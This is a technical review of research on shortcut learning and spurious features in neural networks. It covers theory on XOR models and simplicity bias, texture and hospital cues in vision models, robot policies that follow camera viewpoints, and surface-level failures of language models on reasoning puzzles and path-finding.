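*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how a network discovers a nonlinear rule while a linear shortcut is available, which linear classifiers and fixed kernels cannot show. In its model, each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither number on its own helps predict the label. The third number is a spurious feature that equals the label except in a small share q of examples. A two-layer network learns from fresh batches of this data.

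At first both features grow by a similar factor at each step, but the spurious one has a large head start. It correlates with the label by itself, so the gradient pushes every neuron towards it at once. The push towards the XOR rule is smaller by a factor of about √d. The network's predictions soon follow the spurious feature on nearly every input. In the second phase, most examples have large margins, so their gradients fade and the XOR feature almost stops growing, which is a case of gradient starvation in a nonlinear network.

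LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut still dominates after the network has trained for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the counterexamples. The proof requires the counterexamples to become vanishingly rare, with q far below 1/log d.

The outcome can differ when the share of counterexamples, q, is fixed. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough q, the spurious weights grew too large and then shrank, which let some neurons learn the XOR rule. In a simplified single-neuron model, the XOR feature grows at the rate 2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q), which is about 0.40 when q is 10% and 0.09 when q is 1%. The network in the simulations also retained the spurious feature, but in different neurons from the XOR feature. This is encouraging for last-layer retraining, which assumes that a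 network has learned both features.

Tsoy and Konstantinov had reached a less hopeful conclusion about long training in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024). They proved that early in training, the neurons of a network initialised with small weights cluster around a few directions, however many neurons there are. On XOR-like data, the simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better, and experiments with pairs of digits and photographs supported this.

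The optimiser may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while SGD with small batches favours the core feature. Their analysis assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, which is much of what has to be proved in the XOR case. In their tests on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias and random noise in the images increased it. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, in *The Rich and the Simple*, show that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, is less prone to simplicity bias than SGD. But Adam made no difference in the two-dimensional experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, so changing the optimiser does not reliably reduce the bias.

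### When more data removes a shortcut and when it adds one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, leave out the steps of training and ask which rule gives the shortest description of the data. To describe N labels, one can first write down a rule and then correct its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

L(rule) + N × (average cost of a label, given the rule)

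A complex rule takes many bits to describe (L) but may reduce the bits needed to encode each label. If training selects the rule with the fewest total bits, networks should switch from a simple rule to a more accurate one when the number of training labels, N, exceeds the difference in L between the two rules divided by the bits saved per label.

Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which they could vary each feature. In one setting, the shape of the digit always gave the right label and colour did so 75% of the time. Encoding a label takes 0.81 bits on average if only the colour is known, and none if the shape is known, so more data removes the shortcut. If the shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, for instance, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 2,500 examples.

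In the other setting, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, which leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Each image also carried one of 100 binary patterns that identified its environment. Colour and environment together determined the label exactly, but a network had to memorise the patterns to use them. The networks relied on shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the patterns when given more. Because the patterns would be useless in a new environment, a smaller training set can give a more robust model.

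The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many settings. However, the predictions relied on an empirical estimate of L, which the researchers obtained by training networks on each feature alone and measuring the excess loss they accumulated before learning it. The result therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they rely on when the features are available together. The networks were small, and their reliance shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

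### What each account assumes and predicts

The accounts are largely compatible, since several mechanisms can operate in the same network. They differ in the conditions they require and in what should weaken a shortcut:

| Account | Main assumptions | What should weaken the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation | Almost linear network, logistic loss, features of unequal strength | Limiting the size of the outputs |
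| Geometric skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Linear classifier, perfect core feature, training to convergence | New counterexamples that include hard cases; copies of old ones have no effect |
| Statistical skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Linear classifier, perfect core feature, training that stops early | Balancing the groups, even with copies; very long training |
| Kernel (Lim and colleagues) | Linear network, clustered data, squared loss | More equal clusters or less variance within them; limiting outputs is not enough |
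| XOR (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Two-layer network, fresh data, very rare counterexamples | A fixed share of counterexamples and longer training, according to simulations |
| Description length (Marty and colleagues) | Network picks the rule with the lowest total cost | More data if the core rule is more accurate in training; less data if a complex shortcut is |

Copying the existing counterexamples would thus reduce statistical skew but not geometric skew. Collecting new ones could reduce both.

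### Shortcut saturation

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where balancing the data, the obvious remedy on most of these accounts, was the worst choice. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to classify the sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even, and the researchers varied how often this gave the right answer in training. They counted a run as successful if the model at some point scored 100% on a test set in which the shortcut was always wrong. Each figure below is the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

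| Model | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang's explanation is shortcut saturation. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it have almost no loss or gradient. In the two-feature model of gradient starvation, there were no other examples to learn from. In Chou and Hoang's setup, 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut and keep producing large gradients. A two-layer model seems to have enough capacity to learn the correct rule from them, while a one-layer model keeps relying on the shortcut.

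Measurements inside the models fit this account. At the 90% setting, the two-layer models first learned to attend to the largest number. By the end of training, the two-head models that succeeded gave it 22% of their attention on average, while those that failed gave it 62%.

The evidence from gradients is less clear. At the same setting, the gradient from counterexamples was 16.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples in two-layer, two-head models, and 8.8 times as large in one-layer, one-head models. A ratio near 9 is expected if a model has simply stalled, because the two groups' total gradients then cancel and the other examples outnumber the counterexamples nine to one. Only the excess over 9 in the two-layer models suggests something more, and it varied widely between runs.

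At the 50% setting, the shortcut is no better than chance, so the models that failed there cannot have failed by relying on it. They never fully learned the rule for the sum, and may have memorised the training examples instead. The experiment shows that learning a shortcut first can help a model find a difficult rule, but not that imbalance cures an existing reliance on a shortcut.

Imbalance helped in all four versions of the task that Chou and Hoang studied in detail, but a second layer did not always help. On one version, a one-layer model did better than every two-layer model. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head models reached a perfect score at the 90% setting, but 15 of those 21 later fell back towards the shortcut. In these tasks, the shortcut was wrong at least 10% of the time. The XOR proof suggests that the benefit of imbalance should disappear as counterexamples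 become much rarer than that.

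## Shortcuts in image, medical and robot systems

In most of the experiments above, the researchers built the shortcut into the data. With photographs, X-rays or recordings of robots, researchers have to identify a cue the model may be using and then find a test that separates it from the intended one.

### Texture and shape in photographs

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify objects by shape or by texture. It used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. Human volunteers and four CNNs trained on ImageNet sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50, one of the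 CNNs, did so 22% of the time.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. Ordinary ImageNet does little to make a network learn the overall shape of objects. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary images but only 10% of repainted ones.

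Later work casts doubt on how far the original networks depended on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer also covered the background with texture and carried over pieces of outline. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

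Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in normal photographs. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed fine texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shape of an object's parts. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images. The smoothing removed only about half of the measurable texture, so this test probably understates how much the network used texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. Even so, the results suggest that ResNet-50 relied heavily on local shape.

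Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested networks on clean images of shapes and of textures. They scored a network's texture preference by how highly it ranked the right label for textures compared with shapes. ResNet-50 scored 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, but 0.77 on the original conflict images. The clean-image score measures how well a network recognises each cue, not which cue it follows when the two conflict, so a network could recognise both equally well and still follow texture in conflict images.

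Many newer models behave more like people. On the shuffled images, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy, and a version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, kept 76%. Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on very large image collections, rely more on shape than texture. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still relied mostly on texture when tested on a set of small images.

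Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also seem to lean towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of the prompt can shift this preference. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on seven other conflicts between cues. In one, the picture had the name of a different object written across it. Gemma-4-12B named the pictured object 93% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 57% and people 68%.

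Prompts that asked for either the object or the text raised the share of requested answers above 96% in both of these models and two others. Prompts worked much less well when one photograph partly covered another. The same four models chose the photograph behind only 54% to 68% of the time when asked for it. For several of the cues on which prompts worked poorly, a simple classifier could barely recover the cue from the image encoder's output, so the language model received little information about it.

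### Hospitals in chest X-rays

Shortcuts can also come from how data are collected. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

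The figure of 0.931 was misleading even for the first two institutions. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. On the combined images, a rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

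This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the institutions varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
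| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The easier it was to predict the diagnosis from the hospital, the better the networks did on data from the sources they were trained on, but not on data from Indiana. It is less certain whether performance in Indiana fell, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

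Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used scanners from a different manufacturer. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

In microscope images of tissue, fine texture is a core feature, and shading or camera effects are potential shortcuts. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images of tissue, textiles and other textured materials. Removing the broadest variations in brightness and colour from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on in-distribution images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. They found that large pretrained models, including models made for tissue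 images, can also rely on these variations.

### SpuriVerse

Nobody can list all the spurious features in the training data of a large vision-language model. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong.
2. The researchers asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious feature might explain. It proposed 1,717, of which human annotators accepted 194. An umbrella, for instance, might lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is visibly shining.
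3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
5. The researchers kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

This left 124 spurious correlations. The last step changes the cue and keeps the question and answer fixed, but its 30-point threshold is a difference of only three pictures. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each picture would reach that threshold by luck about 13% of the time, so some of the 124 may not be real shortcuts.

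On the 124 original images, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the set consists of questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. The generated pictures with the spurious feature are a fairer test. The best model on these, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

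A prompt that told models to look for spurious features and disregard them raised GPT-4o from 16% to 42% on the original images. Fine-tuning achieved more. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of the correlations and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, original images | Qwen, original images | Llama, ordinary images | Qwen, ordinary images |
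|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with the feature | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. But the models may partly have learned to reject the obvious answer, because the most obvious cue in every generated training image points to a wrong one. Their loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary images suggests this possibility. Rejecting the obvious answer would itself be a shortcut, and it would also work on the held-out correlations because they were selected in the same way. Testing the fine-tuned models on images where the obvious cue is right would help distinguish the two explanations.

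### Shortcuts or missing knowledge

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, tested 15 models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 20 datasets. The best models did well on many datasets of everyday objects, even in drawings and paintings, but most scores on medical and molecular images were close to chance. When asked whether tissue contained a tumour, GPT-4 was right 47% of the time and Gemini 49%, while a specialised model reached 95%. Exceptions included Gemini's 57% on skin lesions, where random guessing would score 14%.

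Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations: the models might misunderstand the question, fail to extract the relevant visual features, or not know which features go with which diagnosis. Longer prompts that explained the categories gave little benefit, and GPT-4 did much worse with them. The visual features seemed adequate, because a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features reached 83% on CT scans for COVID-19, while CLIP itself scored 50% when matching the scans to written labels. Labelled examples in the prompt helped, and eight of them raised Gemini's accuracy on CT scans from 54% to 81%.

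The researchers therefore accept the third explanation, a kind of knowledge gap. The evidence favours this over shortcuts, because the errors showed no consistent pattern and the models had no successful rule that a shift could break. However, the classifier trained on CLIP's features may itself have used a shortcut. Its 83% score shows that the features distinguish the two groups of scans, but given the results of Zech and colleagues, one cannot assume that the classifier relied on signs of disease.

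Examples in a prompt can also introduce a spurious correlation. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of coloured digits that paired each class with one environment, then tested it on the opposite pairing. Its accuracy fell from 90% without examples to 49% with two, and was 80% with eight. Gemini's accuracy rose from 47% to 58% with eight examples. Without a comparison using balanced examples, it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's drop came from the misleading pairing.

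### Robots that follow the picture instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. Developers usually fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations. If the camera was in one position for every demonstration of one task and in a different position for every demonstration of another, the model can infer which movements to imitate from the image alone and fit the training data without using the instruction.

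Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested whether robot models follow the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. They fine-tuned models on two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then gave the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. The shortcut rate is the share of these crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the viewpoint. For π0, a widely used robot model, the rate was 99%. π0 never completed the instructed task in a crossed trial, although it succeeded in 70% of trials with the pairings used in fine-tuning.

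Their remedy, task scrubbing, leaves the cue in the images. A small classifier learns to identify the task from the model's visual features, while the visual part of the model learns to make this classifier fail. The features that reveal the task therefore keep changing, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide for the rest of the model. The table gives averages over three training runs, with ordinary training before each arrow and task scrubbing after it.

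| Model | Shortcut rate | Success in crossed trials | Success with familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |

One of the three π0.5 runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, which the average does not show. The researchers also used results from crossed trials to choose the scrubbing strength for each model, which a developer who does not know the shortcut could not do. They tested only two tasks at a time.

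The method also worked on a physical robot told to place a cup on the left or right. In training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background both matched the instructed side. After ordinary training, a variant of SmolVLA followed these cues in every trial where they conflicted with the instruction. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all of these trials. The strength of the cue made a large difference, as the shortcut rate after ordinary training was only 17.5% when the cup's colour was the only cue. These results come from one training run per condition.

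### Changing the cue while the task stays fixed

Crossing the cues gives stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in success does, because a model that relies on the shortcut should attempt the other task. After ordinary training, SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of the simulated crossed trials, but it never attempted the other task. The unfamiliar combination disrupted it in some other way, and someone counting only successes could have mistaken this for a shortcut.

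In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested the robot policy π0.5 on a coffee-making task before and after placing three to five irrelevant objects on the table. Its success rate fell from 90% to 58%. With training that directed its attention to the relevant objects and the robot, the rate fell only from 92% to 85%. The surroundings therefore affected the policy, but the test cannot identify which cue it had learned, because the added objects did not point to any particular wrong action.

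Finding a cue in a model's features also doesn't prove that the model uses it. After task scrubbing, Gerigk and colleagues could still train simple classifiers to predict the task from the visual features, even though most of the models no longer used this information to act.

The altered test must also be solvable, or any model would fail it. The retrained models serve as a control for this. π0 completed 48% of the crossed trials after scrubbing, so the new viewpoint did not make the instructed task impossible.

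## Shortcuts and rule learning in language models

Language models can also reach right answers by following surface patterns. An early demonstration came from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the wrong reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed that models of the time relied on heuristics such as word overlap. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" share all their words, so a model with this heuristic concludes that one follows from the other. Researchers have since tested much larger models by changing the surface of a problem while keeping its logic the same.

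### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle that most people find easy. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions with different small values of N and M and gave each version to a model at least 30 times.

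*Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tests whether language models can work out how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had one brother and four sisters. In the study's preprint, averaged over all versions of the problem and several prompts, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most other models scored below 20%.

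Control questions about the same family rule out some simple explanations for the failures. Models that scored zero on the original puzzle were correct nearly every time when asked "How many girls are there in total?", which also has the answer M + 1. They could therefore do the addition and count Alice as a girl.

The most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters stated in the text. A model would give this answer if it repeated the number stated for the group it was asked about, a rule that works when the question is how many brothers Alice's sister has. But the better models did not follow this rule consistently. When the text also stated that Alice is female, GPT-4o was right nearly every time with one or two sisters and much less often with four or six. The number of sisters should not affect accuracy, so GPT-4o was not reliably following either a general rule or a fixed shortcut.

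Models trained to reason at length did better. On a harder puzzle about cousins, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20%, while OpenAI's o1-preview was right almost every time in all six versions. On a puzzle about circles of colleagues, o1-preview scored below 60% on one version and above 80% on another, although the two versions differed by only one number. This is weaker evidence than GPT-4's change from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. With 30 attempts per version, a gap of 20 points is less than two standard errors, and comparing six versions makes a gap that large more likely to appear by chance.

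High scores on such puzzles can also mislead, because once a test is public, a good score may partly reflect training on it. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on puzzles published before its release than on later ones. They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on puzzles of this type, and its performance rose from zero to strong.

Multiple-choice tests also contain surface cues, such as the length of the answer options. In *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the length of the options in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, but not the questions. The score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, rose from 60 to 89 with one change and fell to 36 with another. The researchers report that models tend to prefer longer wrong options. GPT-4o lost 25 points when the type of problem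 changed, but that drop is harder to interpret because a different type of problem may also be harder.

A complementary test makes a small change to a problem that does alter the solution. A model that has memorised the original problem is likely to give the original answer. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) rewrites mathematics problems so that they look almost the same but the original method no longer applies. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changes one phrase in elementary school problems, which could reduce the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%.

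### Sentence structure and subject matter

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a less obvious cue, the order of parts of speech in a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure. For example, facts about countries might all take the form "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [answer]".

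The researchers then tested the models on the same facts, reworded using either the structure from training or one from another subject area. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Wording | Usual structure | Structure from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
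| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites hardly changed the score, while using a sentence structure from another subject area lowered it by more than 50 points with the original wording. Smaller models showed similar drops. The experiment shows that models can learn to use sentence structure as a cue, but its design encouraged them to do so. The sentences were designed not to state what kind of fact they expressed, so only the subject and the structure indicated which fact to supply. An ordinary question such as "Which country is Paris in?" states the kind of fact required.

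Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in finished models. In a task about the sentiment of short messages, with synonyms in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% on familiar combinations of message and template to 36% on unfamiliar ones, and OLMo-2-7B's fell from 85% to 48%. However, the researchers counted a combination as familiar if the model had answered it correctly in the original wording, and unfamiliar if it had answered incorrectly, so lower scores on the unfamiliar ones would be expected whatever the cause. They could not confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on these templates, and they did not test reasoning models.

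### New maps and longer paths

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps, which let them control exactly what the models had seen. They pretrained the models on random walks on all the maps, including the test maps, so the models could learn which points are neighbours. They then fine-tuned the models on shortest paths from one map only. Given a start and an end, a model had to write the whole path as compass directions, without intermediate reasoning.

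The models found more than 90% of shortest paths on maps they had not seen in fine-tuning, as long as the paths were no longer than those in the fine-tuning data. They had therefore learned something general about finding paths. But they did much worse on longer paths, even on the map used in fine-tuning. This is a failure of length generalisation, the ability to solve longer instances of a problem than those in training.

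One possible reason is that a longer path contains more places to go wrong. To test this, the researchers split each long path into two parts of familiar length and asked for each part separately.

| Result | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, among cases with both parts correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

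Success on whole paths falls by 24 points between the two columns. If only the parts had become harder, it would have fallen by about four points. Most of the loss comes from cases where the model can solve both parts but not the whole. Output length alone does not explain this, because the random walks in pretraining were even longer.

Data coverage strongly affected performance on new maps. With a small training budget, training on many questions with one solution each led to 94% success, while training on fewer questions with 32 solutions each led to 82%. Success levelled off at about 90% once the questions covered around 64% of the points on the training map, if each starting point had at least four destinations. Adding destinations could not make up for low coverage. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 examples from one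 category of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 72% when they included ten solutions per problem.

Adding a few longer paths to the training data fixed the problem with length, whereas better coverage of the map did not. When the researchers added paths of 32 or 34 steps, amounting to about 1% of the training data, success on paths of 30 steps rose to nearly 90%. Adding a much larger number of paths of 22 or 24 steps helped only a little, and adding paths of 80 steps reduced success. The remedy works by bringing the target length inside the training range, so it does not show that the models learned a rule for paths of any length.

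Neither RL nor extra computation at test time removed the limit. RL, which rewarded each valid shortest path, kept performance stable through repeated passes over the data, whereas supervised fine-tuning began to overfit, but RL never beat the best fine-tuned model. A correct path is easy to compute in this task, so the result is weak evidence about whether RL can produce new solution strategies where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Sampling ten paths and keeping the most common or the shortest one could raise success, but success still fell steeply with length.

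*Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?* (Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models that, unlike these, could reason before answering. Each problem was a list of conditions such as "either a is false or b is true", and the model had to decide whether all of them could hold at once. If it answered yes, it also had to give values that satisfied every condition. Standard algorithms solve such problems in time proportional to the length of the list.

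Requiring these values exposed a shortcut in Llama-3.3 70B, which scored about the same as a model would by always answering yes without checking anything. On lists of ten conditions that could all hold, it answered yes every time but gave valid values in only 1.7% of cases. On contradictory lists of five conditions, it was never right.

Qwen3-Next 80B did much better on short lists, giving valid values for 92% of lists with ten conditions, but for only 8% of lists with 50. If each condition carried the same independent risk of error, the rate would have fallen only to about 65%. As with the paths, the models became less reliable as the problem grew, even though each step remained simple. All the models named so far date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

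### Recursive language models

If a model can solve the parts of a problem but not the whole, giving it the parts one at a time may help. In the shortest-path results for 31 to 40 steps, solving two parts separately would raise success from 53.0% to 79.6%, but someone would first have to supply a point on the shortest path at which to split it.

A recursive language model divides a problem into subproblems, solves each in a new, empty context and returns only the answer. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning instead keeps every intermediate step in one growing text. To evaluate "double 2, square the result and add 1", a recursive model would open one context to double 2, which returns 4, and another to square 4. Neither context would include the rest of the expression.

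Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that this isolation also changes which rule a model learns. They assume that training selects the rule with the shortest description among those that fit the data, much as Marty and colleagues did for coloured digits. A shortcut is any rule that agrees with the intended rule on all training inputs and has a shorter description. Suppose a model has to recognise strings made of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. If no training string has more than four symbols, the only positive examples are 01 and 0011. A list of these two strings fits the data and may be shorter than a rule that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

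Such a shortcut does no harm in-distribution. If a rule takes k bits to describe and fits n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7%. The bound is even lower for a shortcut, which takes fewer bits to describe. Yang and colleagues also prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one, and that the imitating model's description is longer by only a constant factor plus a fixed amount. The recursive model therefore has little advantage when there is enough data from one distribution.

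The extra text can do harm under distribution shift. Yang and colleagues prove that if a chain-of-thought model has found a rule shorter than every rule that reads only the current subproblem and fits the training data, the model must fail on at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears alone. If it solved every training subproblem alone, the same rule would fit all the training data by reading only the current subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

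In their experiments, six-layer transformers evaluated arithmetic expressions whose answers were single digits. The training examples had worked solutions of up to 595 tokens.

| Length of the solution, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

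These results do not show that the chain-of-thought model used a shortcut, because it also had to read longer texts than any in training. Most of the recursive model's contexts stayed within the range of lengths seen in training, and its accuracy fell mainly where some exceeded that range.

To look for shortcuts directly, the researchers planted a cue in the worked solutions, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer during training. When the cue no longer matched the correct answer, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, and 93% of its answers matched the cue. The recursive model scored 87%, but it could not see the cue, so the comparison was bound to favour it. Developers who use the recursive method must also know how to divide a task so that each context contains everything its subproblem needs. In these experiments, the training examples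 showed how to divide the task.

### Longer reasoning during training

Isolated contexts keep a model from seeing shortcuts. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a model reason for longer during training can also make it rely less on shortcuts, even if its in-distribution score has stopped improving.

A small example shows how repeated computation can exclude wrong rules. Five points lie on a ring, and the intended rule moves each point to the next one. The training data include the destinations of four points. A model that can represent any function may fit these four and send the fifth anywhere. A model that must produce its answer by applying one function on these points six times in a row can fit them only with the intended rule. With five points, six applications always end on a loop, so every output must belong to one. Three of the five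 possible destinations for the last point are excluded because they would leave some outputs leading into a loop without belonging to it. A fourth would create a loop of four points, but six steps around such a loop amount to two steps, never one. The intended rule is possible because six steps around a ring of five amount to a single step.

The example is artificial and depends on there being six repetitions. With five, every point on the ring would return to its start, and the model could not represent the intended rule. Xue and colleagues also prove a result for models that can still use shortcuts. If training penalises the shortcut more than the general rule, longer computation can shift such a model towards the general rule as that rule becomes easier to express.

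One experiment used looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly before producing an output. The models had to trace a chain of four jumps through a sequence of symbols. The positions visited had an even sum in the training data and an odd sum in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. In-distribution accuracy was close to 100% after about two loops, while OOD accuracy kept rising until about 44 loops.

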